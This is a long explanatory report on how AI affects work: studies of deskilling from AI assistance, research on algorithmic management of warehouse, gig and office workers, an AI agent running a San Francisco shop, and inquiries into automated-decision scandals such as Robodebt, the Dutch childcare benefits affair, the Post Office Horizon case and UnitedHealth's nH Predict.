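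Maier's experiment mainly tested whether people could learn to rely on AI less. After each practice problem, some participants received a short AI-written note describing how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. The notes roughly halved their odds of requesting a complete answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by 51%. The 51% figure is uncertain because Maier and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and the usual 95% interval just includes no effect. People who received notes also scored about the same as those who had never had AI, so the notes may only have prevented a loss. A points system that rewarded people for working without help reduced their use of the assistant but did not improve their test results.

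In a study of logic puzzles, AI seemed to slow learning instead of reversing it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) analysed 124 people who had to put six objects in order from a set of clues. They worked unaided for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could spend points on AI help, then unaided again. Each request revealed the correct place of one object. People with no access to AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those whose requests took more points and 1.32 for those whose requests took fewer. This order is consistent with help interfering with learning, but even the difference between the largest and smallest gains was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

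The number of requests for help did not predict how much people improved, but those who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved modestly more. One more minute alone out of the 20 was associated with answers about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster. People who like puzzles may both work alone for longer and improve more, so the time alone may not be the cause. Wu and colleagues also found that scores achieved with AI overestimated how well the same people would later do without it. An employer who sees only a new recruit's AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate how well the recruit would do without AI.

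Some evidence comes from settings closer to real training. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI help weakened programmers' understanding of concepts and ability to read and debug code as they learned a new tool. Participants who stayed mentally engaged while using AI still learned. Liu and colleagues count the experiment among the studies with small samples, but reading and debugging are skills people need to review code written by an AI agent. In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did better during practice but worse in a later exam without it, and did not notice that they had fallen behind. A version that coached students without giving full answers avoided much of the harm.

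Liu, Maier and Wu all tested people in a single session of about an hour or less, so their results can't show whether the effects last until the next day. Longer studies are scarcer, but Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui that found lasting deficits among undergraduates after coursework with AI. The case that AI can keep beginners from learning is thus stronger than the case that it takes skills away from experts. The effect on beginners depends heavily on whether they ask AI for answers or for help finding them.

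### If the system is always there

Most people now do little mental arithmetic and hardly miss it. A defender of AI can argue that spotting adenomas is similar, because if the software runs for every patient, it matters little how well the doctor would do without it. Two reviews cited by Margondai and colleagues, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills, which supports this view.

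van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study published under the same title, describe what doctors may gain in exchange. They call it skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. A doctor might spend less effort scanning every frame of the video and more on exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see, or on deciding which growths matter.

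Relying on the software can easily benefit patients overall, even if it weakens doctors' skill. Suppose the software raises detection by five percentage points when it is on, and reliance on it lowers detection by six points when it is off. If it is on for 900 of every 1,000 patients, doctors find adenomas in 45 more patients and miss them in six more, a net gain of 39. The software would have to be off nearly half the time before patients were worse off overall.

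That average lumps together urgent work and work that can wait. During an outage, a clinic can often rebook a colonoscopy, but a pilot whose autopilot disengages has to fly the plane immediately. According to Margondai and colleagues, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, which they need most when the automation fails. An outage at one supplier could also affect many hospitals at once, leaving them unable to take one another's urgent patients.

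Even when the software is running, it can fail to help with an unusual case, leaving the doctor to work unaided. At the veterans' hospitals, it did not improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, growths that can lead to bowel cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues left these lesions out of the detection rate, but accept that any deskilling might be worse for them because finding them takes more mental effort, though nobody has tested this. Pedersen and colleagues raise a similar concern about patients with inflammatory bowel disease, whose abnormal tissue may look unlike anything in the software's training data.

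The reply based on mental arithmetic also depends on the skill having no further use. Liu and colleagues point out that fractions are a foundation for algebra. An adult who stops doing fractions by hand may keep the algebra they learned at school, but a child who never learns fractions may not learn algebra either. So the reply is more convincing for experts who let a skill lapse than for beginners who never acquire it.

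Somebody has to be able to check the system. Checking a calculator's answer takes far less skill than working it out by hand. Anyone who gets 1,780 for 387 times 46 can tell that they mistyped something, because 400 times 50 is 20,000. In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, the information scientist Kevin Crowston includes the ability to verify a calculation among the skills that society should treat as non-negotiable. There is seldom such an easy check for medical images or legal arguments, so a person may need most of the skill the task originally required to notice that the software is wrong.

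A doctor's skill at finding adenomas is valuable even if the software never breaks down. Suppose the software marks 90 of every 100 adenomas, and a doctor searching independently finds 70%, including 70% of those the software misses. Together they miss three. If the doctor's detection rate falls to 50%, they miss five, and if the doctor looks only where the software has drawn a box, they miss ten. The hospital might still be pleased, because 90 is better than the 70 its doctors used to find alone. To notice that the doctor has stopped contributing, it would have to measure performance with and without the software, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

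## Whether algorithmic management takes away workers' discretion

Workers can keep all their skills and still have no say in how to use them, as happened to Taylor's labourer Schmidt under a human supervisor. Algorithmic management therefore takes away discretion only if it leaves workers with less than a human manager did. It can also take away some kinds of discretion and leave others. A courier who chooses her hours may have no say over her route, while an office worker with fixed hours may decide how to do almost all of her work.

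### One shift in a warehouse

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use algorithms to control workers and identifies six ways they do so. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. A warehouse picker, who collects the items customers order, could experience all six in one day.

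Suppose a warehouse picker's handheld scanner shows her one item and its shelf, and shows the next item only after she has scanned the first. She can't see the whole list, so she can't plan her own route or leave the heavy items until last. This is an example of restricting, where software shows only certain information and allows only certain actions. The scanner also suggests which aisle to take, an example of recommending. She could ignore the suggestion, but a slower route would count against her.

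Kellogg and colleagues describe a large warehouse company whose scanners recorded when workers were late and when they searched a bin that did not contain the right item. A program used these records to rate each worker with a score. If someone's score stayed lower than expected, the program alerted a manager to redirect them.

The record can easily miss work that the picker has done. Suppose her target is 120 items an hour, or one every 30 seconds, and she spends six minutes clearing up a broken jar. If she works at the target rate for the rest of the hour, she finishes with 108 items. Her score is then 10% below target, though a manager standing beside her would have seen why.

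For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon's warehouses, observed workers' online communities and interviewed 16 workers. They found such gaps between recorded and actual work, and somebody had to step in to resolve them. The picker's freedom to deal with the jar therefore depends partly on whether a manager will correct her record afterwards.

The last two functions, replacing and rewarding, attach consequences to the score. Replacing means dismissing workers who fall short and quickly finding substitutes. Warehouse managers usually use the scores to decide whom to dismiss, whereas a delivery platform can automatically close a courier's account when a rating falls below a set level. Rewarding means using the same data to give compliant workers points, a better ranking or better jobs.

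Before algorithms, assembly lines set the pace of work and company rule books told people how to do it. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithms differ because they cover more of what a worker does, respond immediately, adjust to what people do and are often hard to understand. A courier may not know which rule lowered their rating, whereas an assembly line worker can see how fast the line is moving. Employers also have a financial reason to control very small actions. The delivery company UPS calculated that saving each driver one minute a day would be worth almost $15 million a year.

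### Drivers, sales staff and counsellors

More than one in five people in New York do gig work, according to *Surveilled and Directed* (Swaner, 2026), and many of them worry about how much the apps direct them. On paper, they have more freedom than a picker because they can usually decide when to log in and which jobs to accept.

A company can leave workers free to refuse jobs but make that freedom less useful by withholding information and penalising workers who refuse often. In the studies that Kellogg and colleagues reviewed, Uber did not show drivers where a passenger was going until they had accepted the trip, so drivers couldn't easily judge whether it would pay. Drivers who turned down too many trips risked losing their accounts. Those studies date from 2020 or earlier, and the apps may have changed since.

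Software can direct skilled staff in much the same way. A telecommunications company used a machine-learning model to recommend which customers its salespeople should pursue, without showing them the reasons. The recommendations often contradicted the salespeople's judgement, and because they earned commission, following a bad one could cost them money. They pretended to comply. This led to a conflict with their employer, which eventually fired many of them.

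Losing discretion isn't always bad. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, connects people in distress with volunteer counsellors. Its software found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times as likely as "suicide" to indicate that somebody needed emergency help, and began putting messages that contained it at the top of the queue. Counsellors had less say over whom to answer first, but the time high-risk texters waited for a reply fell from 120 seconds to 39, and few counsellors would want that choice back.

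### What workers and managers report

The largest survey on the subject is AIM-WORK, which the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, conducted in 2024 and 2025. It asked 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries about the digital tools they used, how their employers monitored them and which management tasks software performed. About 24% said that software automatically allocated their working time. In Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* (2025), three of the researchers sort workers into six groups:

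| Group | Share of EU workers | Link with working conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No digital tools | 6% | – |
| Digital tools only | 33% | – |
| One form of monitoring and one of algorithmic management | 42% | No significant harm |
| Monitoring of activity, with automatic evaluation | 9% | No significant harm |
| Physical monitoring, with automatic direction | 7% | More stress, less autonomy |
| Every form of monitoring and algorithmic management | 2% | More stress, less autonomy |

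The groups that reported less autonomy therefore make up about 9% of workers. Automatic evaluation without automatic direction is typical of offices, especially in finance and insurance, and was not associated with a significant loss of autonomy. This may be because people who are scored after finishing their work can still choose how to do it. Physical monitoring and automatic direction are common in transport, logistics and mining, where software assigns workers their next task.

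Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) later analysed individual practices in the same survey and found that workers under algorithmic management generally had less autonomy, more difficulty taking breaks and more stress. The link with reduced discretion was strongest where software controlled how people carried out tasks or how fast they worked. Other practices had weaker links, and some went in a different direction. Results tended to be worse for workers exposed to several practices, and they varied considerably between countries. That variation suggests that employers and institutions influence how the software affects workers, as Braverman and Doctorow would expect, though it doesn't show which institutions matter.

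A second European survey covers people who find work through online platforms, such as software developers, teachers and people paid by the small task. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions reports almost 4,000 responses from 15 countries, which it collected with the European Labour Authority. About 78% of respondents said that a platform tracked their time, 67% that it monitored their communications and 53% that it recorded their screens or keystrokes. Eurofound identified four regimes:

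| Regime | Share | Monitoring | Choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive control | 43% | Intensive | Restricted |
| Gamified assignment | Almost a third | Moderate, with strong pressure from rankings and points | Restricted |
| Freelance surveillance | 14% | Intensive | Mostly free |
| Low control | 14% | Minimal | Mostly free |

Surprisingly, some of the most skilled workers had the least freedom. More than half of the software developers, technology consultants and people providing AI services worked under comprehensive control. Only 10% of the developers and 5% of the AI workers worked under low control. Eurofound suggests that platforms can break professional work into small tasks and manage it with methods similar to Taylor's, which had seemed to suit simple, repetitive work.

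Older workers reported less surveillance, with 68% of those aged 50 to 65 saying that platforms tracked their time, compared with 80% of younger workers. Eurofound thinks that experienced people may use their reputations to find platforms with better conditions. If so, they have a form of bargaining power, but it only helps those who can take their work elsewhere. The survey did not cover conventional employment, so it provides little evidence about, for example, a developer with a permanent job at a bank.

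Managers in the OECD's survey of firms, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, reported some of the same problems. They found the tools hard to follow and worried that workers' health was not adequately protected, but they also said the tools often made their own jobs more satisfying. Managers may gain time or certainty from software that makes their staff's work more rigid, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how much discretion their staff have.

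The best survey evidence on bargaining power comes from the Nordic countries. *Computer in command* (2024), by the European think tank FEPS and its Nordic partners, surveyed more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Those under algorithmic management reported less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. But where employees had a lot of influence and managers made decisions openly, firms could use algorithmic management without reducing workers' job satisfaction, trust in managers or sense of autonomy.

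This supports the prediction that the same kind of software leaves powerful workers freer. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same people reported both their influence and their autonomy, and a worker who gets on well with the boss may rate both generously. Everyone surveyed belonged to a union, so the study also can't measure the effect of membership itself. The researchers think workers' influence has limits, since surveillance can become intensive enough to harm people even in a well-run workplace.

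### Why the surveys can't settle the cause

Employers tend to use algorithmic management software for jobs they can easily divide and measure, and workers in those jobs may have had little discretion before it arrived.

A survey can find less discretion among workers managed by software even if the software has no effect, because employers may install it mostly in jobs that already allow little discretion. Suppose 30 of 100 warehouse workers and 70 of 100 office workers can choose the order of their tasks, with or without the software. If employers install it for 80 of the warehouse workers and 20 of the office workers, the survey would find that 38 of the 100 people with the software can choose the order of their tasks, compared with 62 of the 100 without it, a gap of 24 percentage points.

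Comparing warehouse workers only with one another would remove the gap in this example. In real surveys, some of the gap could remain because people with the same job title often do quite different work. A survey could also miss a real loss of freedom. If employers buy the software mainly to restrict workers who have unusual freedom, those workers might lose much of it and still have as much as everyone else, so the survey would show no difference. People who are already unhappy at work may also pay more attention to how their employer monitors them.

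*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) studied gig workers using a statistical method that allows for complicated relationships. Good personnel practices had the weakest link with performance where workers faced some algorithmic control but found the system hard to interpret. The link was stronger where control was light, or where it was heavy but the rules were clear and workers could get mistakes corrected. This suggests that unclear rules may do more damage than strict ones. But more elaborate statistics help only partly, and the paper calls for experiments and for studies that follow workers over time.

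### Experiments in warehouses and offices

The best-known experiment found that workers preferred to have an algorithm assign their work. Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, studied pickers in a Chinese warehouse belonging to the online retailer Alibaba. For 15 days, half of them received their lists of items to pick from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the other half from a person. The machine group rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and picked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently.

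The sample was only 50 workers, although a second experiment with different workers produced similar results. A more serious limitation is that an algorithm set the lists in both groups, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* points out, so the person handing them out only appeared to have a say. Bai and colleagues therefore tested workers' beliefs about algorithms and managers, and neither group had more discretion than the other. Before the experiment, pickers took printed lists from a pile on a table, so the human distributor was as new to them as the machine.

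Workers may have found the machine fairer because they suspected the person of favouritism, and the biggest gains came from workers who cared most about fairness. Suspecting a manager of favouritism is sometimes reasonable. In an experiment described in BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, 242 experienced managers used an algorithm's score to help evaluate an imaginary employee, and their adjustments brought back bias the score was meant to remove.

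A worker who expects unfair treatment from a manager may willingly give up some discretion to avoid it. But being content with a system is different from having control over it, and contented workers may end up with lower pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports that workers managed by AI accepted less pay without losing motivation. An employer could use an algorithm's reputation for fairness to pay people less for the same effort.

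In a newer experiment, an algorithm actually replaced managers' decisions. For *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which prosecutes companies that break environmental rules. In 2023 the agency randomly divided 95 legal analysts into two groups. Managers chose the cases for 39 of them, and an algorithm chose the cases for the other 56. The algorithm was designed to get as many cases completed as possible and spread the work evenly.

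Managers did slightly better than the algorithm. Analysts in the managers' group finished about 40% of cases by the end of the year, and the algorithm lowered that share by about five percentage points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time, so the result is borderline. The quality of the work did not seem to differ, since fines, appeals and appeal results were similar in both groups.

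Ferreira and Cermeño León think managers did better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. Managers also knew who wrote well and who coped with deadlines, which the agency's data did not include. The algorithm was at a particular disadvantage because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the analysts. However, the explanation is uncertain because the fall was not clearly larger for any type of analyst or case. The managers also had fewer analysts to consider than usual, which may have helped them choose better.

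For some randomly chosen cases, the agency also had software show analysts suggested completion dates, which they were free to ignore. The suggestions raised the share of cases finished on time by about four percentage points, though this effect was also borderline and came mostly from cases that managers had assigned. Software that informed people therefore did better here than software that replaced their decision. But only managers lost discretion in this experiment, because analysts were given a list whichever group they were in.

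Software that evaluates work can influence the choices that workers still have. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people produced more when they knew that an AI would judge the results, but the quality was lower for a given amount of work. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models. Nobody told them to work this way, and they seem to have guessed what an AI would reward. A manager who looked only at the volume of work would have missed the change in how they worked.

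Abel, a researcher at Bowdoin College, found that AI evaluation discouraged effort, and that paying people for performance did not solve the problem. Workers thought the AI was less fair, less transparent and less able to recognise good work than a person. An AI that explicitly applied human criteria did no better. Alibaba's pickers, by contrast, thought the algorithm was fairer, but it assigned lists of about 20 items and did not have to judge quality. People may accept an algorithm that shares out similar tasks but still resent one that judges the quality of their work.

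These experiments provide more evidence about productivity and fairness than about discretion. The ideal test would give every team the same software, randomly vary how much freedom it allows, and record how often workers change the order, method or pace of their tasks. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that automatic direction reduces discretion depends mainly on the surveys and on how the software works. The claim is still fairly safe for the picker who sees one item at a time, because the scanner prevents her from choosing the order.

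### How workers get round the system

Kellogg and colleagues call resistance to algorithmic control "algoactivism". It includes individual workarounds, organising on online platforms, public argument and legal action. Workarounds are the easiest to start, but they usually change the least.

Amazon's warehouse workers call their workarounds "tricks". Cheon and Erickson compare them to the games that the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw and played in a factory that made aeronautical parts. Burawoy's fellow workers sped up their machines to beat their quotas and earn as much as possible. They became absorbed in winning, which made a dull job bearable, but they also produced more for the company. Cheon and Erickson argue that warehouse tricks can likewise combine resistance with consent. A worker who finds a clever way to meet the target gains some control over the next hour while still producing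 what the company demands.

Workers acting together can sometimes influence the algorithm's output. The Daily Herald describes Uber drivers in Washington who gathered in a car park and turned off their apps at the same time, so that the system would register a shortage and raise fares. They logged back in when the price was high enough. Alex Rosenblat, who wrote a book about Uber drivers, considers such acts essentially futile in the long run because technology centralises power and information. The drivers may still have earned more that afternoon, but they could not stop Uber from changing the software the next day.

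An employer can also learn from workers who disobey. At Alibaba, packers often ignored the software that told them how to pack an order. Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion*, built a version that predicted where packers would depart from its instructions and adjusted those instructions to suit. In a field experiment, departures fell from 30.1% to 24.5%, and packing became 4.5% faster for the packages where departures were likely. The packers' judgement had influenced the instructions, and they still sometimes departed from them. But Alibaba could learn from the packers without asking for their views or giving them a say in the next version, much as Taylor learned from his machinists.

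Wikipedia's volunteers did get a say in how a bot judged their edits. *When Bots Evaluate Humans*, published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026, examines the arrival of ClueBot, a program that automatically removed vandalism from articles. It analyses weeks of public debate from 2010 among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders. ClueBot caught about 70% of harmful edits but sometimes reversed good ones. Contributors couldn't alter the bot themselves, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* (2026), but they could appeal to a committee that decided what it was allowed to do. The developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell over time.

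This restored more discretion than a trick does, because it changed the rules for everyone and gave people a way to object later. It worked in unusually good conditions. The editors were volunteers who could leave without losing pay, the debate was public, and the bot was still waiting for approval. A single case can't show how often such appeals succeed. A picker would need an equivalent of Wikipedia's committee, such as a union agreement or a legal right to have a person review the decision, which the EU's Platform Work Directive gives to platform workers.

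### An AI agent as the boss

The software in most of these studies performs a few management tasks. In 2026 a San Francisco start-up, Andon Labs, let an AI agent attempt nearly all of a manager's work. The agent, Luna, runs a shop called Andon Market and uses one of Anthropic's Claude models. The company gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop didn't need.

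In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presents this as an early glimpse of what an AI boss could be like. The details make Luna look less independent. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but did not apply it until someone told it to look the policy up. Luna then issued repeated warnings and recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

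The legal employer is also a company run by people. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the company, describes its businesses as having no human "decision-makers", which is hard to reconcile with the review of the dismissal. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up.

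Both criticisms are fair, and the case is a poor test of an AI's judgement. Many human managers would have dismissed someone who was late for about three-quarters of their shifts, probably sooner. The case does show that an AI agent can carry out most of the steps of hiring and disciplining staff, with people stepping in at the end. If the people who review its decisions come to approve nearly all of them, they could end up in the position of the Polish clerks.

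An agent like Luna could also help workers because, unlike a scanner, it understands ordinary language. The picker who spent six minutes clearing up a broken jar could not explain this to her scanner, but she could explain it to an agent. This would give her more discretion only if the agent could check her account and had the authority to correct her score.

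## Whether institutions can correct automated decisions

A manager can correct one warehouse worker's score after a broken jar, but a fault that affects thousands of people is harder to put right, especially if the organisation denies it. Inquiries and courts have examined four such disputes in detail. In three of them, a government or state-owned company eventually abandoned or disowned its actions: Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands, and the British Post Office's use of its Horizon system. The fourth, over a tool called nH Predict that is used to plan nursing care for older Americans, is still in court. Some of this software was very simple. Horizon kept accounts, and Robodebt's central calculation was a division.

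### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia pays working-age benefits each fortnight according to what the recipient earned in that fortnight, but the tax office holds annual earnings. From July 2015, the government compared the two records. If they didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, it often spread the annual earnings evenly over the year and demanded repayment of the difference. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme traces this to a Department of Human Services proposal that the Minister for Social Services put forward as a budget measure.

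Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above $150. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. Her annual earnings of $26,000 average $1,000 a fortnight. On that figure she would have been entitled to only $75 a fortnight while unemployed, so the government calculates an overpayment of $425 × 13, or $5,525, even though she owes nothing.

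Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the royal commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours seldom do. Averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Under the older process, officers could obtain payslips from employers before raising a debt. The new process left recipients to find records sometimes more than five years old, and from 2016 an online system could raise a debt without any officer checking it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials that the debts were wrong, but the scheme continued.

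Recipients, legal aid lawyers and journalists made the problem public from late 2016. Official watchdogs did much less. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes the commission's damning comments on the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner. The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

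### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents received childcare allowances in advance, and the tax authority could reclaim them later. Until 2019 it usually treated entitlement as all or nothing. Suppose a parent had childcare costs of €12,000, received an allowance of €10,000 and had to pay the other €2,000. If the parent could prove paying only €1,800 of that €2,000, the authority could reclaim the whole €10,000. Under a proportionate rule, it would have reclaimed about €167.

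From 2013 a machine-learning model helped decide whom to check. It scored applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was Dutch, and sent the highest-scoring cases to officials. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of the score. But people also chose targets without the model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency.

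Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of these families, raised the alarm, and members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the story. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Managers set her memo aside. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

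### Missing money at British post offices

Subpostmasters are self-employed and run local branches of the British Post Office, which held them responsible for money missing from their accounts. From 1999, Fujitsu's Horizon software calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a fault made it record a £5,000 cash delivery twice, it would show that the safe should contain £10,000. The subpostmaster would count £5,000 and appear to have lost the rest.

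When the Post Office's Horizon system showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster could not see whether a fault in the system had caused it. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had no option to dispute the figure. A subpostmaster had to pay, or accept the debt for the time being and ring a helpline. Fujitsu's staff could see much more, and could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

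About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, and thousands more paid for shortfalls that may never have existed. Some senior people at the Post Office knew that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors, but the public inquiry found that they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

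The magazine *Computer Weekly* published subpostmasters' accounts in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost his branch, helped to organise the subpostmasters. A group of 555 sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained faults that could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal cleared 39 people in 2021. Most of the others were cleared only in 2024, when Parliament quashed their convictions by law after a television drama caused a public outcry.

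### The case still in court

Medicare Advantage is the private alternative to Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for people over 65. The nH Predict algorithm compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. Its maker, naviHealth, began managing this care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and UnitedHealth bought naviHealth the following year.

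Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, as Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In November 2023, Lokken's estate and other patients or their families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict instead of doctors to decide on coverage, and made staff follow it under threat of dismissal. The news site STAT had reported on the tool eight months earlier.

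Potter also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projection. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, that would allow a difference of less than five hours. Staff would have more room if the target were an average over many patients, but they would still need to offset long stays with short ones.

UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegation. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, use the estimates to plan discharges and help schedule reviews. Coordinators can approve care, but only doctors, of whom there are about 122, can deny it, and according to the company they don't rely on the tool. Even on this account, the tool could influence when a doctor considers ending a patient's coverage, although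 coordinators can change the date.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth's plans refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating parts of the process during those years, but the report does not establish that automation caused the rise. Denials increased when the company tested one automated model. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, this was because the original reviewers had missed evidence. If so, some of the extra denials were correct.

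The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed most of the claims because federal law overrides them. Two claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, survived because the company's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action. The case should be ready for trial in about December 2027, more than eight years after naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealth. No court has yet decided whether the tool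 denied anybody care, or how many people it affected.

| | People affected | Period | Power of staff or users to change the result | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | More than 400,000 | 2015–2019 | Online system could raise debts unchecked | Federal Court case, 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 parents | Mid-2000s to 2019 | Officials decided, without reasons for the risk score | Court reversal in 2019, after press and parliamentary pressure |
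| Horizon | About 1,000 prosecuted, thousands more out of pocket | 1999 to mid-2010s (prosecutions) | Subpostmasters could not dispute a figure in the system | High Court ruling in 2019, legislation in 2024 |
| nH Predict | Not established | From 2019 | Disputed | Unresolved |

### Faulty software and willing officials

To separate the harm done by an algorithm from the harm done by the people using it, it helps to ask what would have happened if the software had worked perfectly, or if a clerk had applied the same rule by hand.

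A clerk with a calculator would have reached the same $5,525 as Robodebt. The software worked as its owners intended, so better programming would not have helped. Automation mainly increased the number of people affected, as investigations rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak. Royal commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to find out how a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. Her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes her surprise at how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

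In the Netherlands, the model influenced which families officials checked. The all-or-nothing rule then required those with a small gap in their records to repay everything, and it would have done so even if officials had chosen families at random. Removing nationality from the model would have made the scheme less discriminatory without making the repayment rule any less harsh.

Horizon is the clearest case of harm from faulty software, because its faults created the false shortfalls. But these accounting errors led to criminal convictions only because people demanded the money, prosecuted subpostmasters and withheld what they knew. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, admitted in its *We apologise unreservedly* that "lots of people made choices over two decades". The subpostmasters took the blame for a system they didn't control, a pattern Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

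The Senate report describes how another insurer, CVS, tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should deny. When a company can compare models by their effect on profits, the software it adopts reflects the result it chose.

These cases mostly support Braverman and Doctorow's view that the people in charge matter more than the machine. But the software also made their choices easier to defend. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and subpostmasters had no access to such evidence. A human bookkeeper who accused hundreds of branch managers of theft would probably have faced more questions.

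### Winning one appeal at a time

Many people successfully challenged these decisions long before the schemes ended. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases while Robodebt was running. But each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunals didn't publish their rulings, and the department didn't appeal them to a more senior body, so it could lose a case and keep using the same method for everybody else.

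The American plaintiffs allege something similar. Patients must normally complete a four-level appeal process before they can go to court. The plaintiffs say that when a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issued another denial, and that it paid any claim that neared the last level. The judge had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true. He let the case proceed without a completed appeal because, on those facts, nobody could have completed one.

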